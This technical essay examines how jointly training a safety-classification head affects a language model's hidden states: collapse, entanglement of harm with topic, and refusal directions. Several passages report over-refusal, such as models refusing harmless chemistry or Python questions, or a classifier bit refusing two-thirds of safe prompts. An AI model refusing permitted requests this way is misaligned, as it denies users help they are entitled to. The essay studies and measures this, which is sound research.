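Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described where this process leads. They trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets, continuing long after the training error had reached zero. Four things happened together in the last layer, which they named neural collapse:

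- The hidden states in each class converged to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common center, became equally long and equally far apart.
- The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the class means.
- The classifier came to choose whichever class mean was nearest.

With C classes, the cosine between any two centered class means approaches −1/(C − 1). For a two-class head the limit is −1, so the means lie on opposite sides of their midpoint and w points along the line between them. Under full collapse, "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I forge a check?" would have the same hidden state, and no computation using only that state could tell them apart.

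Neural collapse describes the training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that it can fail to appear on test images, and that in several settings more collapse during training accompanied worse results on test data or new tasks. Neural collapse is unrelated to "model collapse", which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as the decline of generative models that train on their own output.

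### Measuring variety in four requests

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first for how harmful a request seems and the second for its topic. Training might pull the two classes apart along the first axis or squeeze the differences in topic:

| Request | Before | Pulled apart | Squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I kill a person? | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (1, 0.2) |
| How can I forge a check? | (1, −1) | (5, −1) | (1, −0.2) |
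| How can I kill a Python process? | (−1, 1) | (−5, 1) | (−1, 0.2) |
| How can I cash a check? | (−1, −1) | (−5, −1) | (−1, −0.2) |

The within-class variance is the average squared distance of a hidden state from its class mean. The between-class variance is the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. Before training, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both variances are 1. Pulling the classes apart raises the between-class variance to 25, while squeezing each class lowers the within-class variance to 0.04. Each change leaves the other variance at 1, so both reduce the ratio of within-class to between-class variance from 1 to 0.04.

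The ratio is the same in both cases because one set of points is five times the other. The language-model head may also receive the same input in both cases, because the normalization step before it turns both (5, 1) and (1, 0.2) into a multiple of (0.98, 0.20). Before training, the same request gave (0.71, 0.71). A push exactly along w can therefore weaken the topic signal that reaches the language-model head. The effect is much smaller in a real model, where thousands of other components also contribute to the vector's size.

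Studies of neural collapse often use a matrix version of the ratio, (1/C)·tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺), where Σ_W and Σ_B are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. With two classes, Σ_B is nonzero in only one direction, so the formula measures only the within-class spread along the line between the class means. It is zero for all three sets of points above and does not capture the topic at all.

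*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to BERT while fine-tuning it to label online comments as toxic or not. The paper reported no strong sign of neural collapse within the usual number of epochs (passes through the data). This result is informative despite the blind spot, because the measure covers the one direction in which the classification loss acts directly.

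Effective rank needs no labels. If q_i is the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal direction, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ q_i·log q_i)

This measure equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. For the four requests, it falls from 2 to 1.18 in both cases.

A few very large components can dominate the effective rank. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) found that one direction held 99.5% of the variance at the middle layer of an unmodified Qwen3-0.6B. The effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, which looks like total collapse even though the model was healthy. It rose to 309 after Wang scaled every token's hidden state to the same size.

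A high effective rank doesn't guarantee a good model, either. Wang fine-tuned the same model on eight examples, repeated many times. Its loss on held-out text ended up 75% higher than that of a normally fine-tuned copy, yet its effective rank was 329, compared with 175 for the copy. In this case the damage spread the hidden states out. Wang also combined several such measures into a warning signal, but it detected a problem before the held-out loss did in only one of nine tests.

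Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models on the same texts. If H and H′ hold their hidden states, one row per text, with the average row subtracted from each, then

CKA = ‖HᵀH′‖² / (‖HᵀH‖·‖H′ᵀH′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. It therefore misses rotations that would make an old probe fail. It also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Comparing the four requests before and after training gives 0.73, and erasing the topic altogether would lower this only to 0.71.

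The rank of the weight matrices cannot replace any of these measures. *GRRR* (2026) found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left the singular values of the weights almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behaved differently.

The most direct test is to train new linear probes for properties that the safety label doesn't depend on, such as topic or language. In the example, a topic probe would still classify every point correctly after training, but it would need weights five times as large for the squeezed points. Hidden states in a real model also contain noise, so the probe's accuracy should fall as the topic signal shrinks.

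### Why the generation loss resists collapse

If two texts have the same last-layer hidden state, the language-model head gives them the same next-token probabilities. Next-token prediction therefore depends on many distinctions that a safety label does not record.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proved a minimum for the simplest case, in which the next token is one of two and the context determines which is more likely. Let q be the average probability of the first token, I the information that the context gives about the choice (in natural-log units), and R an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' rows in the language-model head. The average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean is then at least

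16·q(1 − q)·I / R²

After "I can't help with", a refusal might name either killing or forgery. If both are equally common, with I = 0.4 and R = 2, the minimum spread is 0.4. Abrahao tested the inequality behind this result on 286 pairs of tokens in four models. It held for every pair but was loose, with a typical spread 21 times the minimum.

In 13 of the 14 pretrained models that Abrahao measured, 79% to 91% of the variance in the hidden states lay between contexts with the same next token. Broad categories of tokens accounted for only 4% to 12%. This is far from neural collapse, in which all the variance would lie between classes.

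Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, explain why one wouldn't expect collapse here. Next-token prediction violates all four conditions under which it normally appears, whereas a two-class safety head can satisfy most of them:

| Condition | Next-token prediction | Two-class safety head |
|---|---|---|
| At most d + 1 classes | No: tens of thousands of tokens | Yes |
| Classes of equal size | No: some tokens are far more common | Yes, if the data are balanced |
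| Similar inputs share a label | No: one opening can continue in many ways | Mostly, except for borderline requests |
| Training continues past zero error | Rarely | Depends on the developer |

Wu and Papyan still found movement toward collapse when they trained 230 small transformers on simple children's stories. Hidden states for contexts with the same next token were less spread out in larger models and in those trained for longer. The models with less spread also predicted held-out stories better, so losing some variety isn't always harmful.

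Part of this trend may come from the measure. Wu and Papyan divided the within-class variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, while the standard measure uses the square. Their value therefore falls if every hidden state simply gets longer. Abrahao reports that this version produced a false trend with model size in earlier work, and found no consistent trend when using a scale-free measure.

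### When the protection weakens

A short argument limits how much joint training can cost in generation loss. Take the weights that give the lowest possible L_gen, and add a head with w = 0 and b = 0. This head predicts 0.5 for every request, so its loss is log 2. The best joint solution must have a total loss at least as low as this, and L_cls can't be negative, so

L_gen(joint) − L_gen(alone) ≤ λ·log 2

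Perplexity on the training text can therefore rise by a factor of at most 2^λ, an increase of 41% for PreSafe's λ of 0.5 and 0.7% for Li and Kim's 0.01. The limit is lower if the hidden states already separate the classes well. For example, if a frozen probe on the generation-only model has a loss of 0.05, that loss replaces log 2 in the bound, and the limit at λ = 0.5 falls to 2.5%.

Real training may not reach the best solution, and the limit applies only to the text L_gen is computed on. With little generation data, the model can lose any detail that isn't needed to predict that data. For example, if a chat model is fine-tuned only on short English replies, L_gen does nothing to preserve what it knows about French.

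Refusals can weaken the protection against this loss of variety, particularly for unsafe requests. If every harmful request in the data is followed by the same fixed sentence, the model can predict that sentence without knowing whether the request was about poison or fraud. It would need to know if the replies explained what was wrong with each request. The model may later need those distinctions to answer harmless questions on the same subjects.

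The loss of variety also depends on which token positions the head reads. PreSafe's head averages last-layer states that the reply doesn't use. If the generation loss covers only replies, as it often does, those states could all collapse to two points. The collapse itself wouldn't change the reply, though the weight changes that caused it might. The generation loss better protects the state at the last prompt token, because that state determines the first token of the reply.

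Long training increases the risk that the hidden states lose variety, because the classifier's gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. Meanwhile, the model may memorize a small set of replies, and the generative loss on those replies then does little to preserve anything more general.

### Measurements on fine-tuned language models

The idea that fine-tuning makes features less general is older than chat models. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020), Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, froze it, and trained linear layers on its hidden states for six other language tasks. Standard fine-tuning gave worse results on all six than methods that penalize large changes in the model's predictions under small disturbances. The experiment compared only fine-tuning methods, so it doesn't show how much generality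 RoBERTa lost relative to its pretrained state.

*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) notes that training on several tasks at once can prevent this kind of collapse. A generation loss adds a demanding extra task.

An experiment with two heads in *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers attached a small classifier to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it together with LoRA adapters. One task was to predict from a hospital discharge note whether the patient would die within 30 days. When they used only the classification loss, which is like making λ extremely large, the model wrote strings of meaningless word fragments after the 11th epoch. The decline began much earlier, as the labels that the model wrote agreed less and less with those of its classifier from the start of training.

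With the two losses weighted equally, at least 97.6% of the joint model's outputs followed the required format on every task. But Yoon and colleagues selected the joint model for the discharge notes at epoch 5, before the classification-only model had broken down, so part of the difference may come from shorter training. They also trained the joint model on the same output format they used to test it. Neither result includes a measurement of the hidden states.

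*ECHO* (2026) reports a similar breakdown without a classifier head. Llama-2-7B learned to rank lists of driving decisions, without a loss term for text generation. It picked the best option in 99.5% of unseen lists, but almost every text it generated ended up repeating the fragment "textt". Of 17 models trained this way, 14 collapsed. Llama-3.2-3B was the clear exception, so a model's starting weights also seem to affect whether it collapses.

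Hidden states can also lose variety without the generated text getting worse. GritLM matched a generation-only model on generation tests, but *ShiftRAG* (2026) found that GritLM's late layers had a lower effective rank than those of Mistral-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from, and that its hidden states for different tokens were more alike. These differences could come from any part of the fine-tuning, including the generation loss.

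Fine-tuning can change a model's features substantially even without a classifier head. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the features of Qwen models before and after further training. Supervised fine-tuning added many new features and suppressed or abandoned a considerable share of the old ones, while reinforcement learning left most of the old ones in place. A drop in variety after joint training is therefore weak evidence that the head caused it, unless a λ = 0 run shows a smaller drop.

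Safety training without a head may also reduce variety. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model in four stages and then tested how well each version learned a new task:

| After training on | Effective rank, as a share of d | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.74 | 71.0 |
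| General instructions | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Math | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 60.7 |

The new-task score fell most in the safety stage, but that stage came last, when the model had already lost the most. The figures come from one model family and include no measure of variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that safety data are worse than other data. Wang also found that effective rank can rise or fall as a model gets worse, which is another reason for caution.

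These experiments show that training a model only on a classification or ranking loss can destroy its ability to generate, and that adding a generation loss prevents the most visible damage. None of them compared effective rank, or the results of probes for unrelated concepts, between two copies of a chat model that differed only in whether a safety head's gradient reached the backbone.

### Early classifiers and later layers

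A head partway up the network adds another problem, because later layers have to build on the features it has shaped. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*. They looked at networks with "early exits", extra classifiers that let a network stop early on easy images. They added one early exit to a ResNet, an image network in which each block adds its output to a running set of features. The early exit and the final classifier predicted the same label, and their losses had equal weight.

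The early classifier lowered the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%, and lowered it more when placed closer to the input. Huang and colleagues suggest that it made the early features useful for immediate classification but collapsed information that later layers needed. They inferred this from accuracy and didn't measure the features. A DenseNet lost much less accuracy, which supports their explanation because each of its layers also receives the outputs of all earlier layers, so later layers can recover information that one layer has lost. *Channel selection using Gumbel Softmax* (2018) found the same difference between the two designs.

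Transformers add each block's output to a running hidden state, much as a ResNet does, so a safety head in the middle of a chat model could have a similar effect. The effect might be worse, because a safety head needs far less information than the layers above it do, whereas Huang and colleagues' two classifiers had the same task. But Huang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. A pretrained chat model already has features that its later layers can use, and a small λ may leave most of them intact. Obeso and colleagues chose a layer 95% of the way up, which leaves few later layers to be affected.

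### How a classifier distorted an image generator

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) provide the clearest case of a classifier changing what a generator produces. A GAN trains a generator to make images from random numbers and a discriminator to tell those images from real ones. An auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN) also gives the generator a label, such as "dog", and adds a classifier that predicts the label from the image. The generator's loss includes −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the intended label y for the generated image x.

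With two classes, this loss equals log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the classifier's score in favor of the intended label. It keeps falling as s rises, so an image far from the class boundary on the intended side always has a lower loss than one close to it. The discriminator limits how far the generator can raise s, because the images still have to look real, but it doesn't check whether they have the right mix of labels.

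Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, worked out what happens when the generated images, taken all together, match the real ones exactly. Let Q(k|x) be the share of generated copies of image x that the generator made for label k. The average classification loss at x is

−Σ Q(k|x)·log C(k|x)

This is a weighted average of the losses for each label, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the label with the highest C. If the classifier gives an image a 60% chance of being a dog and a 40% chance of being a wolf, the best generator makes that image only when the label is "dog".

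The same loss can be split into two parts:

−Σ Q·log C = Σ Q·log(Q/C) − Σ Q·log Q

The first part is the KL divergence from C to Q, which is zero when the generator's labels match the classifier's probabilities. The second is the entropy of the labels, which is zero when each image has only one possible label. The entropy is fixed while the classifier trains because the generator is fixed. When the generator trains, it can lower the loss by lowering the entropy, which removes ambiguous images from one of the classes.

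For example, suppose the images are single numbers. Classes A and B are normally distributed with means of −1 and 1. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and are equally common, so the boundary is at 0. About 16% of the real examples of class B lie below 0. The generator described above makes none of these for class B and replaces them with positive numbers that belong to class A. This raises the mean of its class B from 1 to 1.17 and lowers the standard deviation from 1 to 0.80. Gong and colleagues saw this separation when they trained an AC-GAN on three overlapping normal distributions.

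They also built a set of handwritten digits in which one class contained zeros and ones, and the other zeros and twos. Half of the digits were zeros, which belonged equally to both classes. As they raised the weight of the classification loss, the AC-GAN produced fewer and fewer zeros.

To fix this, they add a second classifier, the twin, which trains only on generated images. The generator is trained to make the twin fail and the first classifier succeed, so its classification loss becomes log T(y|x) − log C(y|x), where T is the twin's probability. When the twin is well trained, T = Q, so the entropy term cancels and the average loss is exactly the KL divergence in the formula above. With the twin, the share of zeros stayed close to one half at every weight they tried.

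The twin also improved results on photographs. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated and real images by their features, with lower values for a closer match. The last column is a GAN that uses the label inside its discriminator and has no auxiliary classifier:

| Dataset | AC-GAN | With twin | Projection GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 82.45 | 7.22 | 8.92 |
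| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 184.41 | 23.75 | 22.77 |
| VGGFace2 (200 people) | 95.70 | 29.12 | 66.23 |

These figures use a classifier weight of 1, which is a poor setting for the AC-GAN. It scored much better with a very small weight, though its images within each class still looked alike. A separate technique for increasing variety also lowered the AC-GAN's CIFAR-100 distance to 20.94 without a twin classifier.

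A safety head trained on a fixed dataset doesn't have this flaw in the same form, because the dataset determines the examples and labels, and the model can't lower the loss by choosing easier texts. If people label a borderline request "unsafe" half the time, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of "unsafe" is 0.5, and moving the request to either side of the decision boundary raises it. But each request usually appears with only one label, so a model that trains long enough to memorize the data will still push the request to one side.

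The AC-GAN problem also occurs when training raises a classifier's score on the model's own generated text, as happens with some reward models. The model can then improve its score by avoiding borderline text. DIRECTOR has a similar effect without further training because it sharply lowers the probability of any token its classifier is unsure about. This makes replies safer but also removes some acceptable words.

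## Whether the model uses the safety concept that the head reads

Joint training is almost guaranteed to make a safety head more accurate, because the classification loss changes the hidden states in whatever way makes the label easier to predict. Higher accuracy, from the head or a new probe, therefore doesn't show that the model uses the safety concept when it generates text.

Even a very clear safety signal in a model's hidden states can have little effect on the text it generates. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) detected harmful replies with over 99.5% accuracy from hidden states at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Yet the same models almost never stopped a harmful reply once it was well under way.

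### Interventions on the hidden state

To find out whether the model uses a concept, a researcher can change it inside a hidden state and check whether the text changes too. Let v be a unit vector along the concept direction, such as w divided by its length. There are three common interventions:

- Removal replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which erases the component along v.
- Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets how far the state moves.
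- Swapping takes two requests, a and b, and replaces h_a with h_a + ((h_b − h_a)·v)v. Request a then has request b's value along v and keeps everything else.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal on BERT. They trained linear probes for a grammatical property, erased the directions that the probes used, and repeated this until linear probes did no better than guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with erasing the same number of random directions:

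| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right, nothing erased | Words right, property erased | Words right, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for word prediction. They erased the information just before the layer that predicts words, so earlier layers may still have used it.

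The random-direction control is essential because erasing part of speech meant removing 585 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random was enough to cut accuracy to 56.5%. Only the further drop to 12.3% is evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

Steering experiments need a similar control. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, added a harm direction to the hidden states of two chat models. Their judgment of a request flipped in 33% of replies from a Qwen model and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A later test on Llama compared the harm direction with a random direction at matched size, and the harm direction flipped no judgments.

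Swapping in a value from another real request keeps the new value realistic. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the hidden states between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Swapping along a single harm direction changed the model's refusal signal about a third as much as a full swap did. The corresponding share was 38% in a Qwen model and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. So harm is part of what determines refusal in these models, to varying degrees. The experiment measured the refusal signal as a component of the hidden state, so it did not test whether the swaps change the generated text.

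A developer could apply this to a jointly trained model by steering it and the λ = 0 model, each along its own concept direction, and counting the refusals. The size of α should be a fixed fraction of the gap between the average safe and unsafe requests in each model, because joint training may widen that gap. If steering then changes refusals more in the joint model, joint training has made the text depend more on the concept.

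### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

A safety direction could represent "this request is harmful" or "I am going to refuse". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models encode the two separately. They examined hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds markers after the request.

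They sorted plainly worded requests into four groups, according to whether each request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and harmless requests that it answered formed the other. Zhao and colleagues then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to:

| Request | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
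|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The hidden states therefore seem to group by harm at the end of the request and by the model's decision a few tokens later. But *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* itself raises the objection that the later token might also encode harm, but incorrectly, and that this causes the mistakes. The clusters alone can't show which explanation is right.

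Steering gives better evidence. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction from the difference between refused and accepted prompts. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was around 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish their effects. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No".

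For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. For a request about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

The bomb result is more informative than the cake result, because if the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues think the direction directly triggers words of refusal, such as "No". This explanation also weakens the cake result as evidence, since a push toward "No" could hide a change in the model's judgment.

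Other work partly supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.16 between the two in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, but the failed steering test on Llama suggests that the causal result may not hold for every model. The separation can also help detect harmful prompts. On Qwen2, a classifier that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness clusters identified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model, identified 17.8%.

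The link between harm and refusal seems to form mostly after pretraining. In OLMo-3, the chat model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harmfulness directions from late pretraining steered the chat model modestly, while those from any later stage steered it much more. A developer who adds a safety head during fine-tuning therefore does so when training can change how the concept affects the text.

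### What a head learns from refusals and from judgments of harm

The classification loss is lowest when the head predicts its training labels, whether those are people's judgments of harm or a teacher model's refusals, including mistaken ones. If the teacher refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, the head would learn to classify that question as unsafe, and joint training would push the model's hidden state for the question toward the unsafe class.

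The two kinds of label differ only for harmful requests that the teacher answers and harmless ones that it refuses. If the teacher agrees with people on 97% of requests, only 3% of the data distinguish between the two concepts. The head can fit the other 97% with the harmfulness direction, the refusal direction or a mixture.

Whether the head reads harm or refusal may depend on which tokens it uses. The model's refusal decision is easy to read at the last prompt token, while harm is easier to read at the end of the request. PreSafe trains its head on a teacher's refusals but averages over the request's tokens, so the head may track harm more than one would expect from its labels. But Zhao and colleagues found the harm pattern only at the request's last token, not at neighboring tokens, so averaging over the whole request may dilute it.

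To check whether the trained head has learned to detect harm or to predict refusal, a developer can run it on requests where the two differ, such as harmless requests that the teacher refuses. The head should give these requests low scores if it has learned harm and high scores if it has learned refusal.

Labeling by harm also has a drawback. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A single linear head trained on harm has to average over several directions, so it may depend more on the mix of categories in its training data than a head trained on refusal would.

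The replies in the training data also affect how the model links harm to refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* splits safety-training replies into a stock refusal sentence and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. The stock sentence contributed to false refusals, while training on the explanations alone reduced them and kept the model about as safe. A jointly trained model that learns from stock refusals could therefore refuse harmless requests even if its head detected harm perfectly.

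*HARC*, which links the concepts of harm and refusal on purpose, reports no increase in over-refusal. This link is helpful because a model should usually refuse harmful requests, but that reason doesn't apply to a link between harm and an innocent topic.

### How a head can mix harm with chemistry

Entanglement means that one direction comes to represent two concepts. It can occur in the head alone, when w gives weight to both, or in the backbone, when one concept starts to change the component that used to represent the other. Entanglement in the head is hard to avoid. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe gives some weight to other features even in a setup designed to favor only the concept's own features.

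Suppose every unsafe request in the training data mentions chemistry and no safe request does. Let x = (harm, chemistry) be the input to a small linear backbone with output h = Bx. Harm is 1 or −1, and chemistry is 2 or −2 because the topic stands out more than the harm. At first B is the identity matrix, so h = x. Every unsafe training request is (1, 2), and every safe one is (−1, −2).

If w starts at zero, both kinds of example move it in the direction (1, 2). Suppose it reaches w = (0.4, 0.8), with b = 0. The head correctly gives "How can I make a poison?" a score of 2 and "How can I cash a check?" a score of −2. But a harmless question about balancing a chemical equation is (−1, 2), so it scores 1.2 and the head classifies it as unsafe with p = 0.77. A question about forging a check is (1, −2), so it scores −1.2 and the head classifies it as safe.

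Joint training then builds this mistake into the backbone. Each step adds a positive multiple of wxᵀ to B. Both kinds of training example give the same matrix, with rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.6). If the steps add up to half of that matrix while w stays fixed, the first row of B becomes (1.2, 0.4), so

harm component of h = 1.2 × harm + 0.4 × chemistry

Chemistry now changes the harm component. To see the effect on the text, suppose the language-model head refuses with probability σ(2a), where a is the harm component of h:

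| Request | Harm component, before | After | Refusal, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I make a poison? | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 98% |
| How can I balance a chemical equation? | −1 | −0.4 | 12% | 31% |
| How can I forge a check? | 1 | 0.4 | 88% | 69% |
| How can I cash a check? | −1 | −2.0 | 12% | 2% |

Joint training seems to have worked very well on requests like those in the training data. The model refuses more requests for poison and fewer ordinary questions. The problems appear only in combinations that the data lacked. The model wrongly refuses chemistry questions more than twice as often as before, and it answers more questions about forgery.

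Training the head first wouldn't prevent this. Suppose w = (0.8, 0), so that the head gives chemistry no weight. The matrix wxᵀ has rows (0.8, 1.6) and (0, 0), and adding half of it to B raises the harm component of the chemical-equation question from −1 to 0.2. Refusal rises to 60%, which is worse than before. Even if the head measures only harm, the backbone can lower the loss by turning any feature the unsafe requests share into evidence of harm.

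Adding equal numbers of harmless chemistry questions and harmful questions on other topics to the training set would prevent this, because the chemistry terms would cancel and leave only the harm terms in the update. The generation loss can also help if the training text includes ordinary answers to chemistry questions.

Some evidence suggests that correlated labels have this effect in trained networks. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to classify tweets as positive or negative. They then trained a new classifier to predict the writer's dialect, a proxy for race, from the network's hidden states. Its accuracy was 64.5% when dialect and sentiment were unrelated in the network's training data, and 73.5% when they were correlated. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the rise was only 0.3 to 3.9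 points. The network had no generation loss to counteract the effect, so the effect might be smaller in a chat model.

### A matched-pair test for entanglement

To test for the pattern of over-refusal that the chemistry example implies, a developer needs four sets of requests: harmful and harmless ones that involve chemistry, and harmful and harmless ones that don't. Within each topic, the harmful and harmless requests should differ in as few words as possible. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* describes pairs of this kind, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and the same request with "candle" in place of "bomb". It also rewrites each pair as statements, which controls for the difference between commands and descriptions.

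The developer then compares refusal rates in the λ = 0 model and the joint model. In the example, refusals of harmless chemistry questions rise by 19 points, while refusals of other harmless questions fall by 10. The difference of 29 points measures the entanglement. If joint training had only made the model more cautious, both rates would have risen by similar amounts. Steering the joint model along a chemistry direction taken only from harmless requests would test whether chemistry itself causes the refusals.

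Checking that the harmful request scores higher in each pair isn't enough, because this can be true even when no single threshold separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In the example, the harmful and harmless requests score 2 and 1.2 for chemistry, and −1.2 and −2 for checks. The harmless chemical-equation question therefore scores higher than the harmful forgery question. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes the same problem in probes tested on 450 matched pairs of requests, where harmful requests could score above their harmless partners even though the two sets of scores overlapped.

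Several studies suggest that real safety probes depend on features other than harm. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), simple classifiers based on short word sequences did about as well as probes, and the probes failed badly on cleaned data. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), the highest-scoring words included harmless ones such as "say" and "top".

A chat model's behavior can depend on such words too. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) used 51 pairs of child-safety requests that differed in one adjective, such as "explicit" in place of a harmless word. Swapping early-layer hidden states between the two requests in a pair shifted the models' safety behavior in both directions. The generated text therefore depends on something a safety probe might detect, though that may be the adjective rather than the harmfulness of the request.

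### Safe Transformer's safety bit

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, built a model in which anyone can set the safety concept directly. They inserted a module halfway up Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that classifies each request with one bit, s, where 1 means "safe" and 0 means "unsafe". An extra attention block passes this bit to the upper layers, along with some unlabeled bits.

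In the first training stage, the module learns to classify requests while the original model stays frozen. Feng and colleagues used 18,000 everyday instructions as safe examples. Their unsafe examples were 18,000 prompts to which a model had given at least one unsafe response. The loss is binary cross-entropy plus a term that keeps the unlabeled bits close to random.

The second stage freezes the classifier and the lower layers, then trains the upper layers with LoRA to use the bit. Feng and colleagues paired each of 9,000 harmless prompts with a helpful reply and a stock refusal. They set the bit s to 1 for the helpful reply and 0 for the refusal. Because both replies share a prompt, the bit is the model's only basis for predicting which one follows.

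They tested the model on XSTest, setting the bit by hand or letting the classifier choose it:

| Model | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the helpful replies only | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Bit set to 0 | 0.0% | 100% |
| Bit set to 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit chosen by the classifier | 32.8% | 99.5% |

Setting the bit s by hand is a causal test because the prompt and the weights stay the same. Changing s from 1 to 0 turned almost every helpful answer to a safe prompt into a refusal. This shows that training can make a model's text depend on a chosen safety variable, which a classification loss alone can't guarantee. It doesn't show that ordinary chat models use their safety directions, because Feng and colleagues trained their model to respond to s in this way.

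Something besides the bit also causes refusals. With s set to 1, the model still refused 39% of unsafe prompts, almost as many as the original model did. Changing the unlabeled bits affected style but not the answers to factual questions, so the content of a request must reach the upper layers by another route. Information about harm can presumably take the same route.

The test also traces the model's over-refusal to the classifier's verdicts. When the classifier sets the bit, the model refuses about two-thirds of the safe prompts, including the question about killing a Python process. When the bit is fixed at 1 instead, the model answers nearly all of them. The classifier was almost perfect on held-out data from its own two sources, which suggests that it learned differences in topic and wording between everyday instructions and the unsafe prompts, much like the head in the chemistry example.

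Safe Transformer's average attack success rate on three sets of harmful questions was 2.2%, compared with 24.1% for the original model. But its accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 36.1% to 24.0%, while the version with ordinary fine-tuning scored 33.6%. The classifier's loss never reached the backbone, so this drop comes from the inserted module and the second training stage, not from joint training with a head.

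### Gradient reversal

A head can also help remove a concept from the backbone. In gradient reversal, the head trains normally, but the gradient changes sign before it enters the backbone. For a linear head, the backbone receives −λ(p − y)w instead of λ(p − y)w. This trains the backbone to increase the head's loss while the head is learning to detect the concept.

Elazar and Goldberg used this method to remove the writer's dialect from their tweet classifier. During training, the head's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the same as guessing. But when they froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture, it reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on new ones. The pattern was the same for all four combinations of task and attribute:

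| Task and attribute | New classifier, no reversal | New classifier, with reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions another user, dialect | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The formula for a linear head helps explain why the concept can survive. The reversed gradient points along w, so it does not directly affect information in other directions. It is also zero when w is zero. A head at chance may therefore have stopped working while the hidden states still contain the concept. Elazar and Goldberg's heads had a hidden layer, but they too could fail to use information that was still there.

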